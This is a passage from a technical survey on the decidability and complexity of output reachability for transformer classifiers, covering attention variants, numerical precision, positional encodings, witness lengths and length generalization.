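Given 42, the model without the essential connection produced 27 five times. It could still copy sentences, because each copied word depends on only one input word. The counting result closely matches the theory. The translation results show that a connection that is unnecessary in theory can still help a trained model.

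The theorem does not carry over to output reachability for encoder classifiers. The bound 2ⁿ − 1 grows with the input, so it does not limit the classifier to finitely many vectors across all messages. The three proofs for encoder classifiers also show that output reachability can be undecidable for models that are not Turing-complete.

### The feedforward network

ReLU does two jobs in the proofs. The first is comparison. For whole numbers c and r, the expression

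$$\min(1,\ \max(0,\ c + 1 - r))$$

is 0 if c is smaller than r and 1 otherwise. The tiling classifier uses this test to find out whether a cell has a neighbour to its right in the same row. In row 3, it gives 0 for column 1 and 1 for column 3, the last column. The second job is the multiplication of a share by a 0/1 flag, which the counting classifier needs for its products.

Without ReLU or any other non-linear function, uniform attention is too weak for either job. Suppose there is again no mask and no positional encoding. Write xᵢ for the vector at position i and m for the average of all vectors. A layer then computes

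$$y_i = A x_i + B m + c,$$

where A and B are fixed matrices and c is a fixed vector. The average of the new vectors is (A + B)m + c, which is again a linear function of the old average plus a constant. However many layers follow, the output at the end marker remains a linear function of the token shares plus a constant. Multiplying by N turns the condition for acceptance into a single inequality,

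$$\alpha_1 x_1 + \dots + \alpha_k x_k + \alpha_0 > 0,$$

where x₁, …, x_k are the token counts. Output reachability is then easy to decide. If one of the coefficients α₁, …, α_k is positive, a message with enough copies of that token is a witness. If none is, adding tokens can never help, so it is enough to try each one-token message.

This argument depends on uniform attention. When scores depend on the input, attention multiplies queries by keys and compares the results, so it is non-linear. The argument does not show whether this non-linear attention could fully replace ReLU.

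Bhattamishra and colleagues concluded that encoder-decoder models need the decoder's feedforward network to be Turing-complete, because no other component can compute with both the input and the earlier results.

### One layer or two

The counting proof uses two layers because computing a product of two counts takes two rounds of averaging. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues proved that output reachability is decidable for transformers with one layer of average-hard attention, one head, no positional encodings and no mask.

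The label comes from the end marker's position, whose query is the same for every message. Which tokens the head attends to therefore depends only on which tokens occur. Suppose it attends to the a's and b's, and the feedforward network tests whether more than ⅔ of them are a's. With x a's and y b's, the condition is

$$\frac{x}{x+y} > \frac{2}{3},$$

which becomes x > 2y after multiplying by the denominators. The same step works for every test that a ReLU network can carry out on this average. A one-layer classifier of this kind therefore accepts exactly the messages that satisfy some Boolean combination of linear inequalities in the token counts. These inequalities belong to Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition and comparison but no multiplication of unknowns, which is decidable.

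The restriction to one head is essential here. With several average-hard heads, a single layer can check products by comparing fractions with different denominators. Let one head average over the y's and z's, and another over the x's and the end marker. The share of y's in the first average and the share of the marker in the second are

$$\frac{y}{y+z} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{x+1}.$$

For positive counts, these fractions are equal exactly when x · y = z. For example, both are ⅓ when x = 2, y = 3 and z = 6. A uniform head can check equations of the form x = c and x + y = z. The layer can therefore check a system of Diophantine equations, using two more heads for each product.

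If acceptance requires an output of exactly 1, the classifier can output 1 minus the largest error. If it only requires an output above 0, the message needs an extra letter w for each product to supply a safety margin. A wrong product makes the two fractions differ by at least 1/((x + 1)(y + z)). By comparing two more fractions,

$$\frac{y+z}{y+z+w} < \frac{1}{x+2},$$

the classifier can require more than (x + 1)(y + z) w's. (The right-hand side is the marker's share among the x's, the marker and one extra token.) It then accepts only if the original two fractions differ by less than 1/(w + 1), which only a correct product can achieve. So output reachability is undecidable for one average-hard layer with several heads, even without positional encodings or a mask. Several uniform heads would not have this effect, because all their averages have the same denominator N.

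A similar jump in difficulty occurs for prompts of limited length. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, study how hard it is to certify that no prompt in a given set makes a model reveal protected content. Certification is possible in polynomial time for a simplified attention model with one head that sees the whole prompt. The model must use exact rational arithmetic, a fixed vocabulary and a linear rule for choosing between two outputs, and any earlier layers may look only at short stretches of text. With two such heads in one layer, or two such layers with one head each, certification is co-NP-complete, so deciding whether a leaking prompt exists is NP-complete.

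The denominators also explain the difference between one head and two. The output of a single head has the form β + A/B, where each token adds a term to A and a term to B. Since B is positive, the output has the same sign as βB + A, and an algorithm can find the largest possible value of βB + A by processing the prompt token by token. With two heads, clearing the denominators produces products such as A₁B₂, so the best choice for one token depends on the choices for the others.

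### The open case of one softmax layer

Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues left open whether output reachability is decidable for one layer of softmax attention. The proof for one average-hard layer does not carry over directly, even without positional encodings. If the score is 1 for an a and 0 for a b, the a's receive the share

$$\frac{e\,x}{e\,x+y}$$

of the attention. The test "above ⅔" becomes e · x > 2y. This inequality is still linear, but its coefficient e is irrational, and the decidability theorem for Presburger arithmetic covers only rational coefficients.

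The open question also assumes a ReLU network. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues mention that deployed models also use other functions, such as SwiGLU, but do not analyse them. A SwiGLU unit takes two linear functions of its input, u and v, and computes s(u) · v, where s(u) = u/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). Since s(u) − s(−u) = u, two units can multiply any two numbers exactly:

$$s(u)\,v - s(-u)\,v = u\,v.$$

In exact arithmetic, a feedforward network with enough SwiGLU layers can compute any polynomial in the token shares after one round of uniform attention. It can then test whether the polynomial is zero, as in the counting proof, so one softmax attention layer is enough to make output reachability undecidable.

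### Summary of the removals

The last column distinguishes published theorems from arguments that follow from the definitions.

| Component | Role in the proofs | Effect of removing it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Produces 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on without end | Decidable without positional encodings | Theorem |
| | | Still undecidable with the encodings of the tiling proof | Argument |
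| Positional encodings | Supply the addresses in the tiling proof | The tiling proof fails, but the problem is still undecidable by counting | Theorem |
| Residual connection | Keeps a position's token available beside the averages | Decidable under uniform attention without encodings or a mask | Argument |
| | | Still undecidable under average-hard attention, where a head can replace it | Argument |
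| ReLU | Compares numbers and multiplies a share by a 0/1 flag | Decidable under uniform attention without encodings or a mask | Argument |
| Second attention layer | Allows the product of two counts | Decidable for one average-hard head without encodings or a mask | Theorem |
| | | Still undecidable for several average-hard heads | Argument |
| | | Unknown for softmax with a ReLU network | Open |

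## How much numerical precision undecidability needs

In the proofs so far, the classifiers compute with exact numbers and can distinguish 1/900 from 0, or 0.999999 from 1. Computers round, but undecidability does not require infinite precision. The proofs still work if the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length, so that squaring the length only doubles the number of bits.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal call this log precision. In *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022), they make the number of bits a function of the input length and keep the weights fixed. A classifier therefore still has a finite description, as output reachability requires, and only its arithmetic becomes more precise on longer inputs. They point out in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that log precision lets a position store its own number and refer to a few other positions,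 but not store the whole input. Ten bits can number 1,000 positions, but storing a 1,000-token message from a two-token vocabulary takes 1,000 bits.

### What the tiling classifier needs

Theorem 2 of Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange states that output reachability remains undecidable for the tiling classifiers under log precision. The reduction is the same as before. For an input of n tokens and a set of t tile types, they allow

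$$\lfloor 4\log_2 \max(t, n)\rfloor + 2$$

bits, not counting the sign, where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. If there are no more tile types than tokens, this gives 41 bits for 1,000 tokens and 81 bits for 1,000,000.

The largest numbers are the position sums S_i = 0 + 1 + … + i, which serve as the table of row starts. The last sum is 499,500 with 1,000 tokens, which takes 19 bits, and 499,999,500,000 with 1,000,000 tokens, which takes 39 bits.

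The fractions 1/(r + 1) from layer 1 need enough bits after the binary point to stay different for different rows after rounding. A word of 1,000 tokens ends in row 44. The fractions for rows 43 and 44 are 1/44 and 1/45, which differ by about 0.0005. With 8 fractional bits, both round down to 5/256, and the classifier can't distinguish the rows. With 12 bits, they round down to 93/4096 and 91/4096.

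The last layer has to detect a single violation, which contributes 1/n to the average over n tokens. With 1,000 tokens and 12 fractional bits, 1/1000 rounds down to 4/4096. The output is then 4092/4096 instead of 1, so the classifier correctly rejects.

The published proof reserves slightly too few bits for fractions because it assumes that a word of n tokens has at most √n rows. The correct maximum is about √(2n), or 45 rows for 1,000 tokens. With the 10 fractional bits the proof reserves for this length, 1/43 and 1/44 would both round to 23/1024. But the proof also reserves more bits than necessary for whole numbers, so moving a few of them to the fractions fixes the problem without changing the total.

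If the number of bits were fixed, the classifier would accept some invalid words once they were long enough. With 12 fractional bits, one violation among 4,096 tokens gives an average of 1/4096, which is just large enough to represent. Among 4,097 tokens, the average rounds down to 0, so the output is 1 and the classifier accepts. It would accept a word of a million tokens with as many as 244 violations.

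### The counting classifier under log precision

Theorem 2 covers average-hard attention. A small change to the counting proof gives the same result for softmax. The original classifier outputs (1 − |p|)/N², where p is the value of the polynomial and N is the input length. When p is 1 or −1, this is exactly 0, and a small rounding error could push it above the threshold. Changing the output to

$$\frac{1}{2N^2} - \frac{|p|}{N^2}$$

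leaves a margin. The exact output is now 1/(2N²) if p = 0 and at most −1/(2N²) otherwise, so errors smaller than 1/(2N²) cannot change the label.

Log precision can keep the errors that small. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that in a log-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers and weights of moderate size, the rounding errors shrink at least as fast as a power of 1/n. A larger constant in front of the logarithm gives a higher power. The counting classifier has two layers and fixed weights, so a suitable multiple of log N bits is enough.

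### Precision inside and outside attention

The vectors themselves don't need growing precision. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* distinguishes the bits used inside attention, where a head adds up and averages, from the bits used everywhere else.

If the precision inside attention grows with log n, a head sums the weighted values and the weights exactly, divides the first sum by the second, and rounds only the result. With constant precision, the head rounds each position's weight before using it.

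Suppose a head attends uniformly to 20 positions, 15 of which hold an a, and all stored numbers are multiples of 1/16. With growing precision inside the head, the share of a's is 15/20 = 12/16, which the classifier can store exactly. With constant precision inside the head, each position's weight of 1/20 is less than 1/16 and rounds down to 0, so the head returns 0 whatever the message contains.

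The C-RASP proof needs growing precision only inside attention. In the majority test, for example, a message with 500,000 a's and 500,000 b's gives an average of −1/1,000,001. Rounding down to a multiple of 1/16 gives −1/16, which is still negative, so four fractional bits are enough to store the answer. Rounding to the nearest multiple would give 0 and lose the sign.

Rounding down turns a tiny difference into a much larger one, so limits proved for exact arithmetic can fail for rounded arithmetic. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) notes that its own bound on how strongly an infinite-precision transformer reacts to small changes no longer holds once numbers lose precision.

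Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that masked softmax classifiers with constant precision both inside and outside attention, and without positional encodings, can only count up to a fixed threshold. Such a classifier can check that a message has at least five a's, but not that it has as many a's as b's. It can't check multiplications written out in its input, and output reachability is decidable for these classifiers.

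| Bits outside attention | Bits inside attention | Output reachability |
|---|---|---|
| grow with log n | grow with log n | undecidable |
| constant | grow with log n | undecidable |
| constant | constant | decidable without positional encodings or with periodic ones |

### Why fixed precision makes the question decidable

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange prove decidability for a class of classifiers that includes some positional encodings. These classifiers use softmax or average-hard attention and the same number of bits, b, for all computations at all lengths. Their positional encodings repeat after p positions. The proof shows that any sufficiently long accepted message contains a stretch that can be cut out without changing the output. For a classifier without a mask, the argument has four steps:

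1. *The remaining tokens keep their starting vectors.* Positions i and i + p have the same encoding, so cutting out a stretch whose length is a multiple of p doesn't change the starting vectors of the other tokens. A vocabulary of v tokens gives at most v · p different starting vectors. Tokens with equal starting vectors have equal vectors in all later layers too, so no layer has more than v · p different vectors.
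2. *There are finitely many running totals.* Split the message into blocks of p tokens. Each head goes through them from left to right and keeps running totals of the weights and the weighted values. A b-bit number has at most 2ᵇ possible values. Since the numbers of layers, heads and different vectors are also limited, only finitely many combinations of running totals are possible.
3. *Some combination repeats.* If there are more blocks than combinations, the classifier must have the same combination of totals after two different blocks.
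4. *Cut out everything between these two points.* The heads in layer 1 continue from the same totals, add the same numbers and get the same results. The remaining tokens therefore enter layer 2 with the same vectors as before, and the argument repeats layer by layer up to the output.

The cut must leave at least one copy of every kind of block. Otherwise it might remove the only position with the highest score and so change the result of average-hard attention. There are finitely many kinds, so a long message still has room for a cut between the copies that must stay.

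A small example is a head that computes the share of a's by dividing one total by another. There are no positional encodings, so p = 1. Both totals stop growing at 7, the largest 3-bit number.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | b | b | b | b | b | b | b | b | a |
| Total of a's | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
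| Total of all tokens | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The totals after positions 7 and 9 are the same, so we can delete positions 8 and 9. The head computes 2/7 for both the long and the short message. In exact arithmetic, the share would be 2/10 for the long message and 2/8 for the short one, and deleting the positions could change the label.

Repeated cuts shorten any accepted message to below a length bound that an algorithm can compute from the size of the classifier (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, Lemma 3). An algorithm can therefore decide output reachability by trying all messages up to that length (their Theorem 4), although this can take a very large amount of computation.

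Their proof compares rounded attention weights instead of running totals. This leaves a small gap, because two different totals can produce the same rounded weight. Comparing the totals, as in the steps above, closes the gap.

The condition on positional encodings is essential. Suppose an encoding gives position i a single bit, which is 1 if a given Turing machine halts within i steps and 0 otherwise. This encoding is computable and needs only one bit of precision. A classifier that returns the bit at the last position accepts some message exactly when the machine halts, so output reachability is undecidable for classifiers with such encodings. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange also state that the problem is decidable for arbitrary encodings, but they assume that the position number itself has only b bits, so the encoding must repeat or become constant after at most 2ᵇ positions.

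### What fixed-precision softmax can express

Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, found exactly which sets of messages fixed-precision softmax transformers can recognise. Their transformers have no positional encodings, and their mask lets each position attend only to earlier ones. They correspond to a logic whose formulas can

- test which token the current position holds,
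- combine statements with "and", "or" and "not",
- say that some earlier position satisfies a given formula.

The classifier evaluates the final formula at an end marker after the message. "The message starts with b" can be written as "some earlier position holds b, and no position comes before that position". No formula can express "the message ends with b", because a formula can describe what comes before a position but not what comes after it.

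To translate a transformer into this logic, Li and Cotterell use the fact that only a limited number of softmax weights can be positive. If the smallest positive number is 1/16 and the weights add up to at most 1, at most 16 positions can have a positive weight. They call this limit the maximum attention span. A head's result is therefore a sum of at most 16 terms, and a formula can list all the cases. A formula can also count up to a fixed number. For example, it can express "at least two earlier a's" as "some earlier position holds an a and has another a before it".

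The translation from formulas to transformers has to work around the same limit. A head can find out whether an a came earlier by attending to all earlier a's, but if there are too many, every weight rounds to 0 and the head wrongly reports that there are none. Li and Cotterell add another layer to correct this. It looks for earlier positions that hold an a and where the first head did find an earlier a. There are never too many of these, because the first head soon stops finding any. With an attention span of 1, the message "ababa" gives:

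| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | b | a | b | a |
| First head finds an earlier a | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Position holds an a and the first head finds one | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Second head finds an earlier position of this kind | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| At least one head says yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The last row is correct at every position. Every transformer of this class has an equivalent formula, and an algorithm can decide whether some message satisfies a given formula, so output reachability is decidable for the class.

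Average-hard attention has the same power as softmax here, and both are weaker than unique-hard attention. A unique-hard head puts all its weight on one position, so that weight never rounds to 0. With rightmost tie-breaking, it can copy the last token and so recognise messages that end with b.

Li and Cotterell tested their theory by training small transformers on strings of up to 40 tokens and evaluating them on strings of 41 to 500. Each task had 15 training runs. At least one run reached 100% accuracy on each of the five tasks that the logic can express. The best results on the other seven ranged from 52.1% to 90.0%. One of those seven was recognising correctly matched brackets with no nesting, which a C-RASP program can do.

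Although the logic predicted which tasks the models would learn, something in the training, not rounding, must have caused these failures. The models used 32-bit numbers, and the strings never exceeded the models' attention span, so the heads could average over all earlier positions. Huang and colleagues' experiments, with test strings of up to 150 tokens, matched the predictions of C-RASP instead. Neither set of experiments shows which precision model describes trained transformers better.

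### What deployed arithmetic resembles

Hardware uses number formats of fixed width. *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* (2026) lists the usual floating-point formats, from 64-bit double precision down to two 8-bit ones. Each stores a limited number of significant digits and an exponent.

The result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. In 16-bit half precision, the representable numbers between 2,048 and 4,096 are 2 apart, and adding 1 to 2,048 rounds back to 2,048. So (2,048 + 1) + 1 = 2,048, but 2,048 + (1 + 1) = 2,050. If the threshold for acceptance lies between the two results, the same weights and message can produce different labels on different systems. A full description of a classifier must therefore include the order of its additions. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) represents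 this order as a list of which two numbers the system adds at each step.

The cutting argument also depends on the order of addition, because it assumes that heads add from left to right. If a system adds up chunks of fixed size and then adds the chunk totals from left to right, the argument still works with blocks that contain whole chunks. But if the system repeatedly splits the entire message in half, a cut changes how the remaining numbers are grouped, and proving decidability requires a different argument.

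Rounding errors are also harder to control at fixed precision. Many analyses treat floating-point arithmetic as exact arithmetic with a small error. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (2026) objects that this fails when inputs can have any length, because the errors can add up without limit. A half-precision total that increases by 1 at each position stops growing at 2,048. Software often stores the vectors in 16 bits but keeps such totals in 32, where they stop growing only at 16,777,216. This resembles the model with more precision inside attention than outside, except that the precision inside is fixed.

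Low precision can reduce accuracy even on short inputs. *Complexity-theoretic tradeoffs between precision and expressivity in transformers* (2026) reports experiments with a one-layer transformer that tests for equality. At input size 100, the transformer was 100% accurate with 32-bit numbers, did fairly well with 16-bit numbers, and did poorly with 8-bit numbers, though one 8-bit format worked fairly well up to size 50.

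### Is log precision a fair idealisation?

The main argument for log precision is that it allows a theory covering all input lengths. With a constant number of bits, *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) notes, a single number in the network can't represent the input length. Theorems about all lengths then depend heavily on how the network behaves on inputs too long for its arithmetic, which may be far longer than those that matter in practice. The smallest positive half-precision number is 2⁻²⁴, so by Li and Cotterell's formula the attention span is about 16.8 million positions. On shorter inputs, a head can spread its attention evenly without every weight rounding to zero, as in the log-precision model. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* adds that log precision forces a transformer to spread its computation over many tokens,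 as real transformers do, because no single number can hold the whole input.

The argument against letting precision grow with the input is that no hardware adds bits for longer inputs. How much this matters depends on the theorem. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* treats practical transformers with bounded precision as a special case of log-precision ones, so if no log-precision transformer can compute something, no fixed-precision one can either. Undecidability doesn't carry over this way, because a problem that is undecidable for a large class can be decidable for a smaller one.

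By the formula of Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 64 bits and a sign bit are enough for the tiling classifier to handle words of up to 55,108 tokens, provided there are no more tile types than tokens. A word of this length can record the run of a Turing machine that halts after 329 steps. The formula doesn't guarantee that 64 bits are enough for longer runs, but the undecidability proof requires the classifier to check runs of any length.

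## How long the shortest witness can be, and what the decidable cases cost

Whether an algorithm can decide output reachability for a class of classifiers depends on how long the shortest witness can be. Let W(s) be the smallest number such that every classifier in the class with a description of at most s bits either has a witness of at most W(s) tokens or has no witness. W(s) exists for every s because only finitely many descriptions have at most s bits.

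If some computable function B is never smaller than W, an algorithm can decide the problem by computing B(s) for a classifier of size s and running the classifier on every message of up to B(s) tokens. If none of these messages is a witness, no witness exists. An undecidable class therefore has no such B. However fast a computable function f grows, some classifier in the class has a shortest witness longer than f(s) tokens, where s is the classifier's size.

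The converse is also true if an algorithm can run any classifier in the class on any message. If output reachability is decidable, an algorithm can compute W(s) by listing all classifiers up to size s, discarding those without a witness, and searching for the shortest witness for each remaining classifier.

The counting classifiers show how erratic the shortest witness can be. The three classifiers below check x² − dy² = 1 and require at least one b. They differ in a single weight, d:

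| Equation | Smallest solution with y ≥ 1 | Shortest witness |
|---|---|---|
| x² − 60y² = 1 | x = 31, y = 4 | 35 tokens |
| x² − 61y² = 1 | x = 1,766,319,049, y = 226,153,980 | 1,992,473,029 tokens |
| x² − 62y² = 1 | x = 63, y = 8 | 71 tokens |

When d is not a square, equations of this form have a solution with y ≥ 1, so a search for the smallest one always ends. For Diophantine equations in general, no computable function of the equation's size bounds the smallest solution. Similarly, no computable function of a tiling classifier's size bounds its shortest witness. If a machine halts after t steps, its witness has (t + 2)(t + 3)/2 tokens, so a computable bound on witness length would give a computable bound on how long a halting machine can run, and no such bound exists.

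### How long training examples have to be

The same reasoning applies to learning from examples. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) studied an ideal learner, much like that of Huang and colleagues, that returns the simplest function that fits the correct labels of all strings up to some length N. Gold's 1967 theorem implies that such a learner finds the correct function once N is large enough, but it does not give the required N. Chen and colleagues define the length complexity as the smallest N that suffices for every function up to a given complexity c.

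If two functions agree on all strings up to length N, they produce the same training data up to that length. The length complexity is therefore the smallest N such that any two different functions of complexity at most c differ on some string of length at most N. For finite automata with c states, it is 2c − 2. For example, "the length is even" and "the string is empty" each take two states. They agree on all strings of length 0 and 1 and first differ at length 2.

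Chen and colleagues proved that a computable bound on the length complexity exists exactly when an algorithm can decide whether two descriptions represent the same function. Given a bound, the algorithm can decide this by comparing the two functions on all strings up to that length. Conversely, an algorithm that can decide equivalence can be used to compute a bound, by going through all pairs of descriptions up to complexity c and finding the first difference between the two functions in each non-equivalent pair. Equivalence is undecidable for context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as matched brackets, so no computable bound exists for them.

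A witness is a string that the classifier accepts. The classifier for x² − 61y² = 1 rejects every message shorter than 1,992,473,029 tokens. An ideal learner that had seen all of those messages would still conclude that the correct function rejects everything.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* applies the equivalence to C-RASP. No algorithm can decide whether a C-RASP program accepts at least one string, so no algorithm can use a limit on the correct program's size to compute a training length that guarantees correct labels at all lengths. This is true even for programs of depth 2, and therefore for two-layer softmax transformers with a causal mask and growing precision inside attention.

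For smaller classes, Chen and colleagues had found computable bounds. With one layer, strings of length proportional to T² are enough, where T limits the constants in the program. They also found a bound for some two-layer programs. This bound is consistent with the later theorem because those programs cannot contain constant terms such as the 4 in #a − #b ≤ 4, and Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that without such terms they cannot check brackets of limited depth.

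Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest that their theorem helps explain why trained transformers eventually fail on long inputs. The support for this is indirect, because the uncomputable growth comes from programs that encode Diophantine equations, whereas a task like majority needs only one layer, for which the bound is quadratic. The theorem also concerns perfect accuracy at every length, so it does not rule out guarantees about simpler programs or up to a fixed length.

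### The cost with a length limit

If we limit the length of the message, output reachability becomes decidable for every class of classifiers that an algorithm can run. An instance consists of a classifier and a number n, and the question is whether a witness of at most n tokens exists. Theorem 3 of Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange gives the computational complexity of this problem.

The complexity class depends on how we write the length limit n. In unary, we write n as n strokes, and the problem is in NP because the witness itself is a certificate that we can check in polynomial time by running the classifier on it. In binary, a limit of 128,000 takes only 17 digits, so a witness can be exponentially longer than the instance, and the problem is in NEXPTIME. For a given classifier and limit, the search is the same in both cases, but we measure its running time relative to the size of the instance,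 which is smaller in binary.

For classes that contain the tiling classifiers, the problem is NP-complete in unary and NEXPTIME-complete in binary. The proof asks whether a Turing machine can halt within a limited number of steps, and translates this into tiles and then into a classifier as before. The translation takes polynomial time, because the attention heads are the same for all tile sets and the feedforward network grows only polynomially. (The printed proof uses the last row number n as the token limit. A triangle with rows 0 to n has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 tokens, so the limit should be that number.)

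No polynomial-time algorithm can solve a NEXPTIME-complete problem. For NP-complete problems this is only a conjecture, although most researchers believe it.

### Certifying that an output never occurs

A safety check usually has to show that a forbidden output can never occur. A single witness proves that the output can occur, but there is no obvious short proof that it can't. Problems whose "no" answers have short, quickly checkable certificates form the class co-NP. "Does every prompt avoid this output?" is such a problem, because a witness proves that the answer is "no". If a co-NP-complete problem also had such certificates for its "yes" answers, NP and co-NP would be equal, which most researchers doubt.

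Feng and Stiller showed in September 2026 that this task is co-NP-complete for a transformer with two attention layers of one head each. Their model has causal attention and residual connections but no feedforward network or normalisation layer, and its arithmetic needs only logarithmically many bits. The prompts have a fixed length and follow a template in which only certain bits can vary.

The proof uses MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing the vertices into two groups, given a graph and a number K, so that at least K edges run between the groups. The weights encode the graph, and each free bit of the prompt puts one vertex into group 0 or group 1. The first layer computes two numbers for each possible edge. The second layer combines them, and the output rule compares the result with K.

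For example, a square with corners A, B, C and D and a diagonal from A to C has five edges. The prompt bits 0101 put A and C in one group and B and D in the other, so all four sides run between the groups and the diagonal does not. If K is 4, this prompt is a witness. If K is 5, there is no witness, because A, B and C form a triangle and no division into two groups can separate all three pairs. For large graphs, nobody knows a method that always decides quickly whether a witness exists.

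In the two-layer model, the score stays at least a fixed power of 1/n away from the threshold, where n is the size of the instance, so the hardness does not depend on extremely fine distinctions that rounding would remove. Rounding might remove the hard cases in Feng and Stiller's proof for one layer with two heads, where the distance can be exponentially small.

Sampling adds another difficulty. Suppose a model chooses its output at random, and the owner wants to certify that the probability of a forbidden output is at most ½ for every prompt. For general polynomial-time models, even checking one prompt can require counting over exponentially many random outcomes. Feng and Stiller proved that this certification problem is complete for co-NP^PP, the version of co-NP in which the checking algorithm can also call an oracle that decides whether most random outcomes have a given property.

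### Fixed precision without a length limit

With fixed precision and periodic positional encodings, cutting repeated stretches out of a witness gives a computable bound on the length of the shortest one. The bound is exponential in the classifier's size, which Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange define as the sum of the vocabulary size, number of layers, maximum number of heads per layer, vector dimension, period of the encoding and number of bits. An algorithm can guess a message up to that length and run the classifier on it, so output reachability is in NEXPTIME (Theorem 4).

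Such bounds can be far above the true length. In the toy spam filter, the one-word message "hello" is a witness, but the cutting argument guarantees only that the shortest witness has at most a few times 8 × 10²⁸ tokens. This number comes from the running totals that a head keeps. For each of the two possible queries, it keeps three: the sum of the weights and the weighted amounts of *hello* and *prize*. With 16-bit numbers, these six totals have at most 2⁹⁶ combinations, or about 8 × 10²⁸.

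Other classifiers need exponentially long witnesses. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues describe a one-layer classifier with p bits of precision that accepts exactly the strings with at least 2^p a's. Rounding makes this possible. Suppose the smallest positive weight is 2^(−p) and a head spreads its attention evenly over a start token and m a's. Each weight is 1/(m + 1), which rounds down to 0 exactly when m is at least 2^p. With p = 4, fifteen a's give a weight of 1/16, and sixteen give 1/17, which rounds to 0. With p = 32, the shortest witness has about 4.3 billion tokens.

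This example matches the general upper bound for softmax transformers with a causal mask, no positional encodings and constant precision both inside and outside attention. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues translate such a transformer into a formula that can only refer to the current position and earlier ones. The formula can be exponentially larger than the transformer, but if any string satisfies it, then so does some string whose length is polynomial in the formula's size, so the length of the shortest witness is at most exponential in the transformer's size. The length complexity is also exponential, so the training length for these transformers is computable but impractical. It is not known whether a learner needs all strings up to that length or only a small selection.

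Output reachability is NEXPTIME-hard if we allow arbitrary positional encodings whose numbers fit into a fixed number of bits b. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange prove this as Theorem 5, again starting from a machine with a limited number of steps. Here the instance contains no length limit, so the classifier must enforce one. It requires the last tile to be in row n and rejects any word that contains the position just after the end of the triangle. Without the second test, the classifier could misread a much longer word, because position numbers stop growing at the largest value the arithmetic can hold.

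If n is 1,000,000 and there are at most a million tile types, 121 bits are enough, and a witness has exactly 500,001,500,001 tokens. Doubling n adds only about six bits but makes the witness about four times as long.

A periodic encoding would need a period at least as long as the triangle to recognise words that are too long. The size measure counts the whole period, so the classifier would be exponentially large and the hardness proof would fail. For periodic encodings, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange therefore have an upper bound of NEXPTIME but no matching lower bound. For arbitrary encodings, they have the lower bound but not the upper bound, which no longer applies because a b-bit encoding can have a period of 2^b.

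### A counter inside the message

The shortest witness can be much longer still for classifiers with unique-hard attention. Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that its length can be doubly exponential in the classifier's size, and that output reachability for these classifiers is EXPSPACE-complete. The hardness proof needs no positional encodings. It uses a mask that lets each position attend only to earlier ones, and attention picks the rightmost position when there is a tie.

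The proof checks a tiling, as in the first undecidability proof, but every row now has exactly 2^N cells. To keep track of the columns, the message contains the column numbers in binary. Each cell consists of N bits, a tile and the separator #. With N = 2, a row looks like this:

00 a # 01 b # 10 c # 11 b #

A sequence of heads copies the bits of each cell's column number to its separator. Another head attends to the previous separator and checks that the column number has gone up by one, or has gone from 11 back to 00 at the start of a new row. The classifier can also compare the tile with its left neighbour. A message that passes these checks must contain complete rows. For N = 20, a single row has 1,048,576 cells of 22 tokens each, or about 23 million tokens, although the classifier's size grows only polynomially with N.

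The classifier also has to compare each tile with the one in the same column of the previous row. For this, each separator stores its bits and their opposites, so 01 becomes (0, 1, 1, 0). The dot product of two such vectors is the number of bits that agree. Suppose the classifier is checking column 01 in row 3. The scores of the earlier separators are:

| Row | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
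|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | 00 |
| Bits that agree with 01 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Two separators tie for the top score. Rightmost tie-breaking selects the one in row 2, which is the cell the classifier needs. Leftmost tie-breaking would always select the one in row 1.

A row with 2^N cells can hold the tape of a Turing machine that uses exponential memory, and the number of rows has no limit. Bergsträßer and colleagues choose a machine that writes 2^n zeros on its tape and then counts up in binary until every digit is 1. This takes at least 2^(2^n) steps, and the witness needs a row for each step. For n = 8, the counter has 256 digits and the witness has more than 10⁷⁷ rows.

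Exponential memory is enough to decide whether such a witness exists, even though it is too small to store one. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct a temporal-logic formula of at most exponential size for a classifier, and testing whether any message satisfies it takes memory polynomial in that size. The algorithm can guess the message one token at a time and keep only the information it needs for the remaining tokens.

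Output reachability is easy to decide for a finite automaton, but converting the classifier into one first doesn't avoid the computation, because the automaton can be enormous. If an automaton with k states accepts at least one string, it accepts one with fewer than k symbols. An automaton equivalent to the counting classifier therefore needs more than 2^(2^n) states. Bergsträßer and colleagues call transformers "inherently succinct" because a small transformer can replace such a large automaton, and that compression makes verification require so much computation.

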